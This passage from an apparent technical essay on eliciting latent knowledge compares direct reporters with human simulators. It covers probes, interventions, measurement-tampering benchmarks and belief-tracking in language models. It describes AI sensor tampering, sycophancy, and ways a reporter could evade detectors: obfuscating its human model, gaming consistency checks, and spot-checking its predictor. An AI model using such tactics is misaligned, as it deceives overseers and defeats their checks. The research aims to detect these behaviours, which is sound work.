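These methods would work in every case only if the human's beliefs became clear later than the truth or took more information to work out. The robber who tampers first violates the timing condition, and the single activation that reveals a recorded picture violates the information condition. An early-reading reporter could therefore be a human simulator. But the conditions might hold often enough for the methods to be useful, and some experiments on language models bear on this.

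Information about whether a statement is true often appears early in a language model. Bürger and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using a model's internal state. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B gave the best results, and a classifier using layer 12 of that model reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut truths and lies. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer available to a linear probe.

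In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model represents the truth but outputs something else. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They trained a probe at each layer on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can learn to track either one. The training data leave the same ambiguity between a direct reporter and a human simulator.

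Probes on middle layers mostly continued to track the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose choosing the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one. They score each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then pick the first layer with at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over 0.5. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. With this rule, their best method was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, and it recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth.

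This is encouraging for methods that favour early features, but the errors in these experiments are unlike a human's beliefs about a video. In one task, the model has to determine whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". A model could check this without processing the meaning of either sentence, so the wrong answer might well be available before the right one. A human belief that depends on something equally superficial could also be available first.

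A reporter that reads late features isn't necessarily a human simulator either. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes with the correct answers, the probes recovered the truth from the final layer almost as well on Bob's prompts (0.862) as on Alice's (0.867), so a direct reporter could have used this layer.

In other cases, the model may never settle on the truth. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. It measured how strongly a model preferred the correct answer to the user's incorrect one at each layer. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, a preference for the correct answer grew from around layers 16–19. With the opinion included, the preference shifted towards the user's answer at about the same depth, and the model did not strongly prefer the correct answer at any earlier layer. This measures which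 answer the model is inclined to give, so the model may still have represented the truth in some other form. But it is evidence against the simple account that models first decide what is true and then replace it with what the user thinks.

Finding out where a reporter reads is also difficult in practice. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three kinds of sycophancy in a language model were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the relevant part of the model's state there had little effect on the output. Removing it a few layers later had about 80 times the effect, which peaked at layer 22 for one kind and layer 26 for another. The output wasn't settled until around layers 32–33. Experimenters therefore can't rely on probes to learn which features a reporter reads, and have to change the features and see whether the answer changes.

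## Changing the world state and the observation separately

A change to the world state W usually changes the observation O as well, so an answer that changes with W could come from either reporter. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change each variable while holding the other fixed. Suppose the reporter is asked whether the diamond is there. If the diamond disappears but the forecast footage still shows it, a direct reporter switches to no, while a human simulator that reads the footage keeps answering yes. If the footage changes but the diamond stays, only the human simulator's answer changes.

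### The two controlled effects

Count yes as 1 and no as 0, as before. The controlled effect of W is the average answer with the diamond present minus the average answer with it absent, when the experimenter fixes the footage at the same value o both times:

E[answer | do(W = 1, O = o)] − E[answer | do(W = 0, O = o)]

The controlled effect of O fixes the world state at w instead:

E[answer | do(O = 1, W = w)] − E[answer | do(O = 0, W = w)]

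The direct reporter answers W, so the first expression is 1 − 0 = 1 and the second is w − w = 0. For a human simulator that reads only O, the first is o − o = 0 and the second is 1 − 0 = 1.

| Reporter | Controlled effect of W | Controlled effect of O |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reporter | 1 | 0 |
| Human simulator that reads only O | 0 | 1 |

These values don't depend on how common tampering is. The average effects of W calculated earlier, 1.00 and 0.99, were hard to tell apart because tampering was rare.

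### Effects along separate paths

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) contrasts controlled effects with "natural" ones. For a controlled effect, the experimenter chooses the value at which to hold the intermediate variable, while for a natural direct effect the variable keeps the value it would have had without the change. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin if and only if they receive a certain treatment, which works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without it they would take no aspirin, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin at a dose above zero.

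Pearl extends the natural version to any set of paths through a causal graph. To isolate a path, we give the new value of a variable to the equations on that path and the old value to the others. In the SmartVault, W can affect an answer directly or through the footage. If 1% of cases involve tampering, changing W from 0 to 1 has these average effects:

| Reporter | Total effect | Along W → answer | Along W → O → answer |
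| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reporter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The total effects are almost equal, but they travel along different paths.

Effects like these are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl notes, researchers would have to test the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. These effects are easy to measure in a neural network, since an experimenter can run the same input as often as they like.

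A network also lets us separate the effects of paths that share a variable. Suppose a robber's arrival changes W, and we want to know how the arrival affects the answer other than through the footage. We must then give the reporter the new value of W while the predictor computes the footage from the old one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that a variable shared in this way generally makes the effect impossible to identify, as *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains. In a network, the experimenter can take the two values of W from separate runs.

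### States that the predictor could occupy

A controlled effect can mislead if the experimenter forces the predictor into a state that no input would produce. In the three-variable example, the footage always shows the diamond when it is there. When the diamond is missing, the footage shows it only if someone has tampered with the camera. If an experimenter sets W = 0 and O = 1 but leaves T = 0, the state is inconsistent, and reporters that agree on every real input can give different answers in that state.

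For example, the human simulator described earlier reads W and T instead of the footage. If T = 0 and the experimenter sets O to some value, the simulator's answer depends on W and not on O, so the simulator has the same controlled effects as a direct reporter.

A reporter that is always right on real inputs can also look like a human simulator. Suppose a reporter answers yes only if the diamond is in the room *and* the footage shows it. On real inputs, the footage shows the diamond whenever it is in the room, so the reporter is always right. But if the experimenter holds W at 1 and sets O to 0, its answer changes from yes to no, as a human simulator's would.

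Both problems disappear if the experimenter also sets T, so that the state remains possible:

- To change W alone, compare W = 1 with W = 0 while T = 1. The footage shows a diamond both times. Both human simulators keep answering yes, and both accurate reporters switch to no.
- To change O alone, compare T = 0 with T = 1 while W = 0. The footage changes from an empty pedestal to a diamond. Both human simulators switch to yes, and both accurate reporters keep answering no.

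A real predictor represents far more than three variables, and an edit can contradict any of them. If an edit removes the diamond from the predictor's state but leaves a record showing that nobody entered the vault, it is unclear what a direct reporter should report. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a similar difficulty with imaginary sensors. Suppose a model learns to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and every sensor in training is real. If the model can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, it might predict what happens when someone types a false description into the dataset, rather than what the sensor would have shown.

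The experimenter also has to find W and O inside the predictor and edit each without disturbing the other. Suppose they freeze the finished footage, but the human simulator reads a rough forecast that the predictor computes earlier. Changing W changes the rough forecast, so the simulator's answer changes and it passes as a direct reporter. (Whether an edit reaches everything that represents W is a separate problem.)

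### Staged tampering

Staging the tampering is another way to get these pairs. Someone who knows the truth produces two cases with the same footage, one with the diamond in place and one where a trick hides its absence, and gives both to the predictor. This doesn't require finding W inside the predictor, and both of the resulting internal states are possible because real inputs produced them.

However, the two cases differ in more than W. Only one contains signs of the trick, and a reporter might respond to these signs rather than to the missing diamond.

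The results may also not apply to tampering that nobody staged. The Alignment Research Center considered training reporters in simulated worlds, where the developers know the whole truth. It objected that a wide range of realistic simulations would be very hard to build, and that a reporter could be direct in simulation but not in the real world.

Hidden tampering may not resemble visible tampering. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, an AI starts by committing to its next 50,000 actions and installing a device that cuts power to its motors if it deviates from them. Changing one action to make the tampering visible would trigger the device and prevent the tampering, so an experimenter who searched similar plans for a visible version wouldn't find one.

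### The measurement-tampering benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first sizeable test of this kind for language models. Each example in its four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the measurements are meant to reveal. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted set but are sometimes wrong in an untrusted set, whose true answers are never used in training.

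The dataset closest to the SmartVault consists of short Python programs. A vault object starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" run code. Three measurements then check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents. In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports the shine and contents expected with the diamond inside. The robber then removes the diamond, and all three measurements still come out positive.

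Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. They score a classifier by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. This score is close to the controlled effect of W with O held at 1. A classifier that uses only the measurements can't separate the two groups, so it scores 0.5.

All the datasets share this structure:

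| Dataset | What the classifier has to determine | Measurements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines |
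| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition on a list | Three properties of a rewritten version of the text | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a function is correct | Test results | No technique beat the baselines |

One of the more successful techniques takes a model that predicts the measurements and deletes the direction in its internal state that separates cases where all the measurements are positive from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the probe has to use W once O is gone. Another technique trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since these often come from failed attempts at tampering, and then uses that probe to look for successful attempts.

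Roger and colleagues say in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained with the true answers on the diamond dataset, but in another that some almost matched it. They are clear that the techniques fell well short of the probe on text properties and function correctness. The datasets were fixed, so nothing in the experiments was trying to evade detection.

Another reason not to treat a high score as evidence of a direct reporter is that a technique can succeed by detecting T instead of W. If the measurements are all positive but the diamond is gone, someone must have tampered, so a tampering detector can separate real from fake positives except when someone tampered and the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of the validation set for the diamond dataset, because either kind of detector would remove an AI's incentive to tamper. That makes sense for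 their purpose, but those cases are needed to tell whether a classifier detects the diamond or the tampering.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a later paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), uses less information. Its method trains several classifiers at once to separate concepts that always agree in the training data. All the classifiers have to fit the labelled data. On unlabelled data, the method finds the examples where they disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. With two classifiers, one might learn to track the diamond and the other the measurements. The method did about as well as existing ones on the measurement-tampering benchmark, without using any measurements from the untrusted set. Someone still has to pick the right classifier, and Daniels and colleagues suggest doing this with a small number of true labels. Staged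 tampering could supply these labels.

Other researchers look for anything unusual in how a model reaches its output. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed this approach for the same vault and cameras. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They trained detectors on Alice's easy questions and checked whether the detectors flagged Bob's hard ones. In the original version, a detector could succeed by detecting the name, so they introduced 16 names of each type, which made detection harder on most tasks. The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked across all models and tasks.

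These detectors also seem to respond to something more like T than W. On one of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, a detector scored 0.81 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.77 where they differ. It did no better when Bob was wrong, so it was probably detecting that the model was in Bob's mode.

### Rewarding answers that differ behind identical footage

All the tests so far work only if someone knows the truth in at least a few cases. The proposal to reward reporters for varying their answers, from the Alignment Research Center's contest, was meant to remove this requirement.

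The random-seed reporter described earlier defeats this by sampling a world from the viewer's beliefs. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct reporting, it remains so with a random seed added.

The reward can even favor the random-seed reporter over the direct reporter. Suppose some footage leaves a viewer 90% sure the diamond is there, and 1% of the states with this footage are disguised thefts. If we pick two of these states at random, the random-seed reporter gives different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The direct reporter does so about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), because the diamond is nearly always there.

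Checking the direction of the change solves this when we know the truth. The answer should be yes in the state with the diamond and no in the state without it. The random-seed reporter answers yes equally often in both, so its average controlled effect is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, compared with 1 for the direct reporter. It gets both halves of a pair right 9% of the time in this example, and at most 25% of the time whatever the viewer believes, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten independent pairs right.

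An experimenter who can't tell which state contains the diamond can't check whether the reporter's answer changed in the right direction, and knowing the size of the change isn't enough. Passing the test is also weaker evidence of a direct reporter if the training used similar pairs, because a simulator of a human who knows about every staged trick would answer those pairs correctly.

Several entrants tried to reward *useful* variation instead. In the most common version, a second model guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets more reward when the guesses are accurate. Random choices might be too hard for the second model to decode, but the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions where the human has no idea of the truth. Limiting the reporter to short, consistent answers would block the simplest codes. The Alignment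 Research Center replied that the reporter can always choose some details freely, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is also such a detail when the footage doesn't settle it.

### Consistency across similar inputs

Christiano and colleagues proposed another check that can be used without knowing the truth about any single case. If two worlds have nearly identical actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one. A person comparing the answers might find the difference suspicious.

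Sam Marks won a prize from the Alignment Research Center for proposing a related idea, that training could penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25 seconds, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the viewer sees no sign of the theft. The direct reporter gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

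It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The distance between the predictor's internal states may be a poor measure, because the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny edit that greatly changes the meaning. A direct reporter's answers would then change abruptly, while a human simulator's might look smoother.

Christiano and colleagues also worked out a statistical version, using the earlier case where the SmartVault has independent 1% chances of stopping the robber and of tampering with the sensors. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. X raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor accounts for this. The human can see X but still puts the chance at 1%.

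Over many cases with X, the direct reporter reports tampering in 49%, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.49%, as we would expect if the two reports were independent.

The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases, and a viewer who sees this thinks it equally likely that the defence worked or that someone tampered. The human simulator therefore assigns about 25% to tampering and 25% to a safe diamond over all the cases, but only about 0.25% to both together, when independence would give about 6%. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, which is the figure for cases where the diamond looks safe.) The human can penalize this pattern without understanding X, by noticing that the diamond looks safe much more often than they expected and that the reporter treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive.

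The counterexample is a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjusts the answers to cancel those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the footage.

To do this, the reporter has to identify which way the human's expectations are wrong, and running the whole predictor on many inputs to find out could take more computation than answering directly. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's model has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could reveal many of the human's errors, and the reporter could run it many times with relatively little computation. Christiano and colleagues think that some cheating strategy probably always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks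 would be enough to determine the truth. They are less sure that cheating always takes little computation, and think it quite possible that under some consistency check, direct reporting would need much less computation than cheating.

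## When the prediction of the human consults the world model

A human simulator that works only from the footage usually does more work than necessary, because people are usually right about what they can see. If the diamond is on its pedestal in front of a working camera, the viewer will believe it is there, so a model that represents W can predict this belief by copying W. The model needs the footage only when something has misled the viewer.

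Copying W also takes little computation, because the predictor has usually computed W already. To predict the belief from the footage, a model has to finish the forecast and then compute what a person would infer from it. A model that has to predict people accurately with little computation might therefore copy W by default and correct the copy only when there is a reason to.

### The true-belief default

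Psychologists have proposed that people predict each other's beliefs from their own. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), in *Core mechanisms in ‘theory of mind’*, call this shortcut the "true-belief default". Everyday beliefs are usually true, so the best guess about someone else's belief is that it matches one's own.

In the standard experiment, children hear a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The children then say where Sally thinks the marble is. Four-year-olds typically answer correctly, but younger children typically say the box. Leslie and colleagues explain this with two processes. One supplies candidate beliefs, including the true one and one based on where Sally last saw the marble. The other selects the true belief unless the child inhibits that choice, which young children are bad at doing.

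A harder version of the task supports the idea that the true location is the default. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under a box, but not the box with a sick kitten under it, and the kitten moves to another box while she is away. With three boxes, two predictions of where she will go are correct: the box where the kitten is now, and the box it has never been under. Among six-year-olds who had passed a two-box version, 93% chose the box where the kitten is now. Leslie and colleagues explain that Sally's false belief and her wish to avoid the kitten each require an inhibition, and the two cancel out, which leaves the true location selected. Adults show the opposite bias, so this account of how the inhibitions combine applies only to children.

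There is also a rival explanation of why young children fail false belief tasks. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* discusses an experiment by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which 2.5-year-olds had to indicate where a girl would look for her apple. Children who knew the apple's current location tended to point there. They may have been unable to suppress that response, or may not have realised that the girl didn't share their knowledge. In either case, the child's own knowledge of the apple's location determines the prediction about the girl.

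None of this shows that a language model works the same way, but there is some evidence of similar mechanisms. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a "visibility lookback". When a story states that one character can see what another does, this mechanism brings in information about the observed character. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a mechanism in which belief and fact share a location.

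### A simulator with a gate

The three-variable example needs only one more variable to include this shortcut. The resulting gated simulator is a made-up illustration, not a mechanism from the ELK literature. Its gate, G, determines which variable it reads:

- If G = 0, it answers W.
- If G = 1, it answers O.

The gate opens when someone has tampered with the camera, so G = T. On the inputs that can occur naturally, it behaves as follows:

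| W | T | O | What the gated simulator reads | Gated simulator | Plain simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | W | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | W | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | O | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | O | Yes | Yes |

The gated simulator always gives the same answer as the plain one. Without tampering, W and O are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the gated simulator reads. With tampering, both simulators read O.

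The reason training would produce the gate is less obvious. If the training set contains only cases that people can check, T is always 0, and the direct reporter, which copies W and has no gate, fits every label. The gate is more likely to come from a model of people that the predictor already contains. The predictor has to forecast what people do after being fooled, such as an owner who doesn't call the police after a disguised theft, and it needs a correction to get these cases right. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that a reporter could reuse this machinery to answer questions. Wrong labels could also produce a gate, since a gate lets the reporter reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

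The shortcut also depends on how easily the predictor's W converts into human terms. If the predictor represents the vault as a huge number of particles, copying W into a prediction about the viewer requires the same translation that a direct reporter performs. The gated simulator would then contain a direct reporter, a human simulator and a gate, so a plain simulator could be much simpler. A gated simulator therefore seems most plausible when translation is easy, or when the predictor already translates W to forecast people.

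### Four tests on an uneventful case

Suppose an experimenter starts from an uneventful case, with W = 1, T = 0 and O = 1, where all three reporters answer yes. The table gives their answers after four interventions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Intervention | Direct reporter | Plain simulator | Gated simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set W = 0 and recompute everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set O = 0, with W held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
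| Set W = 0, with O held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set T = 1 and W = 0, and recompute everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first test doesn't distinguish between the reporters. The second and third expose the plain simulator, but the gated simulator passes both because its gate stays at 0 and it reads only W. Only the last test exposes the gated simulator, because the predictor then represents a disguised theft, the gate opens, and the simulator answers from the faked footage.

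The controlled effects, which hold one variable fixed while changing the other, depend on how common tampering is for a gated simulator, though they didn't for a direct reporter or a plain simulator. If 1% of test cases involve tampering, the controlled effect of W on the gated simulator's answer is 0.99 and that of O is 0.01, compared with 1 and 0 for the direct reporter. A few failed edits could easily hide this difference.

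Measuring effects along separate paths doesn't distinguish the gated simulator from a direct reporter either. Changing W from 0 to 1 changes the simulator's answer only when T = 0, and then only through the direct path from W to the answer. The average effect is 0.99 along the direct path and 0 along the path through the footage, almost the same as for a direct reporter.

### How the gate gets its value

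These results assume that the gate reads T. A gate could instead compare O with W and open whenever they differ. This changes no answers on natural inputs, because T = 1 matters only when O and W differ.

The comparing gate behaves differently under intervention, however, because the experimenter can make O and W disagree, which opens the gate. If the experimenter sets O = 0 and holds W at 1, the simulator answers 0. If the experimenter sets W = 0 and holds O at 1, it answers 1. Its answers to the four tests are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same as the plain simulator's, so the two tests that hold a variable fixed can once again distinguish it from a direct reporter.

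This requires the model to recompute the gate after the edit. If the comparison happens at layer 10 and the experimenter changes W at layer 15, the gate keeps its old value of 0. The simulator then reads the edited W and looks like a direct reporter. The same reporter can therefore pass or fail the test depending on which layer the experimenter edits.

Unfortunately, the gate that is easier to detect is also less useful to a model. A simulator that compares O with W needs O every time, and once it has O, it could answer O and ignore W. In the earlier count, W, T and O are computed in that order and take one unit of computation each, so the comparing version always uses 3 units. The version that reads T uses 2 without tampering and 3 with it, or 2.01 on average if tampering occurs 1% of the time. The real saving could be much larger, since O stands for a whole video and the inferences a person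 would draw from it. If the shortcut exists because it saves computation, we should expect a gate that reads signs of tampering.

### Turning the gate on

A test can separate a gated simulator from a direct reporter only if it turns the gate on in a case where W and O differ. In an uneventful case, O = W, so turning the gate on doesn't change the answer.

One way to tell the two apart is to find the gate G, then set G = 1 and W = 0 while holding O at 1. The direct reporter then answers no and the gated simulator answers yes. Setting T = 1 and W = 0 produces the same answers and avoids an impossible state in which the gate signals tampering but the rest of the predictor does not represent any.

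The other way is to create a case of undetected error, such as a staged theft that the viewer doesn't notice. This can work even if the experimenter doesn't know that the gate exists. But the trick has to fool the particular human that the reporter simulates. If the reporter simulates someone who checks for every trick that people can devise, a staged theft leaves the gate closed, because that person would work out that the diamond is gone. Only a trick beyond human understanding would open it, and people can't stage one on purpose. Editing the gate would still work in principle, but it is hard to find a variable that is 0 in every case the experimenter can produce.

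A gate might also respond to something other than tampering. The Alignment Research Center encountered a version of this when it considered training a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with a reporter adapted from the previous reporter. (Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals of this kind.) For a simple enough predictor, direct reporting might be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter might need only a small update to stay direct.

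The Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second model of the world, which has little influence on its forecasts at first. A direct reporter would need a new set of translation rules for this model. If those rules are much more complex than a human simulator, it is easier to keep the old rules for the old model and add a human simulator for the new one. The resulting reporter might switch between direct reporting and human simulation depending on how the predictor represents a fact. An experimenter who edits W only in the old representation would observe direct reporting, even after staging convincing thefts there.

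### Disabling the human model

Forcing G = 0 would turn the gated simulator into a direct reporter. It would then read W in every case, including disguised thefts, whichever of the two gates it has. This repair is appealing because it doesn't require training a new reporter or labeling a hard case. It wouldn't work on a plain simulator, which has no gate.

It is hard to know whether the repair has worked. In cases that people can check, the gate is already 0, so forcing it to 0 changes no answers, and neither does disabling an irrelevant feature. To tell the two interventions apart, the experimenter needs a case in which the gate would otherwise be open.

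The predictor may also need the gate for its forecasts. A robber might tamper with the camera and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. To forecast that theft, the predictor has to represent that the viewer will be wrong. If the experimenter forces the gate to 0 everywhere, the predictor may forecast that the robber gives up, which changes W. A direct reporter would then correctly report a world in which the theft never happens. The experimenter should therefore change only the value that reaches the reporter and leave the predictor's own copy alone.

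Removing the predictor's whole model of people would do more damage, and it might not help because the reporter could still model people on its own. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the case where the reporter does this.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, Christiano also considered keeping information about people away from the AI from the start. He thought some would inevitably leak, because human artifacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought training the AI to answer questions would reveal more, enough for it to infer how humans model the world. He was also wary of any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He conceded that his earlier arguments for expecting a human simulator would no longer hold if the information were hidden, and said he might return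 to the idea if other approaches failed.

### Penalizing a reporter that models people

Calvin McCarter's proposal for the Center's contest, which received an honorable mention, leaves the predictor alone and tries to give the reporter "mind-blindness". It uses three models:

1. A human simulator, built deliberately, receives the predictor's picture of what is going on and a question about what a human believes. It learns to predict the human's answer and explanation.
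2. The reporter learns to answer questions about the world.
3. A detector learns to predict the human simulator's activations from the reporter's activations.

Training rewards the reporter for correct answers and penalizes it when the detector succeeds. McCarter examines activations because a reporter's outputs could understate how well it predicts people. It should be harder for the reporter to simulate a person without leaving any sign of the simulation in its activations.

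Without tampering, the viewer's belief matches W, so a direct reporter's activations carry information about the human simulator's activations. If the human simulator is gated, it may hold a copy of W in the form that a direct reporter needs. A detector could therefore do well even when the reporter is honest, and a strong enough penalty would train the reporter to discard W.

A more selective penalty could target information about the gate, which a direct reporter doesn't need when the question is about the diamond. But the owner will also want to ask whether someone has tampered with the camera, and a direct reporter needs T to answer that. In the example, G = T.

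The Center's related proposals included training an auxiliary model on the reporter's activations, measuring how much someone would have to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, and looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known predictor of human behaviour. The Center noted that all of these need a definition of predicting humans that is distinct from reporting well. One option is to test predictions of how humans answer questions they are unsure about, which the training set leaves out. Another is to test predictions of how uncertain they will be. These tests would make the penalty fairer to a direct reporter, since W alone reveals little about a viewer's doubts.

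### Hiding the human model by obfuscation

The Center's counterexample to the whole family is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are hard to understand or reuse. For example, a reporter could store its prediction of the viewer's belief as a single bit and flip the bit on half the inputs, depending on a complicated property of the footage. It would undo the flip just before answering. A detector that hadn't learned the property would find no correlation between the stored bit and the belief.

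The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that many researchers think is possible. The Center says this technique would make it impossible to adapt the reporter to almost any other task, except by running it as a black box. Much simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat the concrete proposals.

If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct reporting, an obfuscated human simulator can be simpler and faster too, because the obfuscation adds comparatively little complexity and computation. It can also do badly on the extra human-prediction tasks that define the penalty. Such a simulator wouldn't help anyone build a good predictor of humans, because undoing the obfuscation could be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch. Either kind of reporter can therefore have a low penalty.

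This worst-case argument doesn't show that gradient descent would find an obfuscated simulator in practice. But McCarter's penalty would reward any step towards one, because the reporter's loss falls whenever the detector does worse, even if the human model is still there and has only become harder to detect.

Giving the detector more training isn't a simple fix. Christiano described the problem for any adversary trying to extract facts about people from a model's internal state. An adversary with enough time to learn may learn the facts itself, so its success no longer shows that the model contains them. With little time or computation, the adversary may miss facts that the model contains but easily obscures.

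Christiano and colleagues had also considered identifying a human simulator by whether it works with different predictors. A plain simulator reads only the actions and the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents these in the same way. A direct reporter depends on the internal details of one predictor. If it tests whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, it will produce gibberish when those nodes represent something else. The training method could therefore penalize a reporter according to how many predictors it works with.

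Their counterexample is a human simulator that memorizes some details of its intended predictor, makes a random spot check before each answer, and outputs nonsense if the check fails. This is easy when the predictor is simple to describe. Two contest entrants suggested also penalizing reporters that someone could easily transform to work with many predictors, but obfuscation gets around this penalty too. A gated simulator might not need the spot check or the obfuscation. It already reads W and T from particular places in the predictor, so moving those variables would disrupt its answers much as it would disrupt a direct reporter's.

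## How language models keep a belief apart from the fact

Some real language models have a structure similar to that of the made-up gated simulator. After the model reads a short story about someone with a false belief, one part of its state encodes a value, such as a color. Another part, the selector, determines whether the answer comes from the character's belief or from the facts. Editing the value affects both kinds of answer in much the same way, while editing the selector can switch the model from one kind to the other.

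### Two colors for one cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, gives models stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models complete one of three endings. The correct completion is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is". The third ending, "The cup is", doesn't specify whose view to take, and the models usually completed it with the true color.

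A model could get some of these right by repeating the last color in the story, without tracking beliefs. To catch this, Steele and colleagues randomized the order of the sentences. They also wrote stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, named the color Carol would believe the cup to be 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last. Models of about 7 billion parameters from three families did well in either order. The main interventions therefore use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

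### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention on a model's whole state at some word would move everything the state encodes, including the color, the object and the grammar of the sentence. Distributed alignment search, a later method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a few directions in the state that carry only the variable of interest:

1. The experimenter picks a base input, where the answer is blue, and a source input, where it is red.
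2. They choose a layer, a word position, and a number of directions, k.
3. Starting from arbitrary directions, they replace the base state's component along those directions with the source's component, and leave the rest of the base state alone.
4. They run the rest of the model and compare its answer with the one the hypothesis predicts, which here is red.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
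6. After training on many pairs, they test the directions on new pairs.

In symbols, let h_base and h_source be the two states, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The edited state is

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base).

Raw success rates can mislead here. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper, describe an experiment in which a cup has one color in reality and another in a painting. They tried to switch the model's answer to the color in the painting:

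| What they swapped in Qwen2.5-3B | Answers switched |
| --- | --- |
| One random direction | 58% |
| The average difference between the two kinds of state | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

Swapping along a random direction switched 58% of the answers, so only the margin above that rate is evidence that the learned directions carry something specific.

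### A shared slot for the value

In the belief stories, Steele and colleagues trained directions at the word that carries the color, using only questions about what Anna thinks, then applied the same directions to questions about the facts. The edits were 87–95% as effective on the fact questions as on the belief questions, depending on the model, after subtracting the effect of random directions. They should have had little effect on the fact questions if the model encoded believed and true colors differently. Training on facts and testing on beliefs gave similar results, as did switching from colors to materials and editing at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

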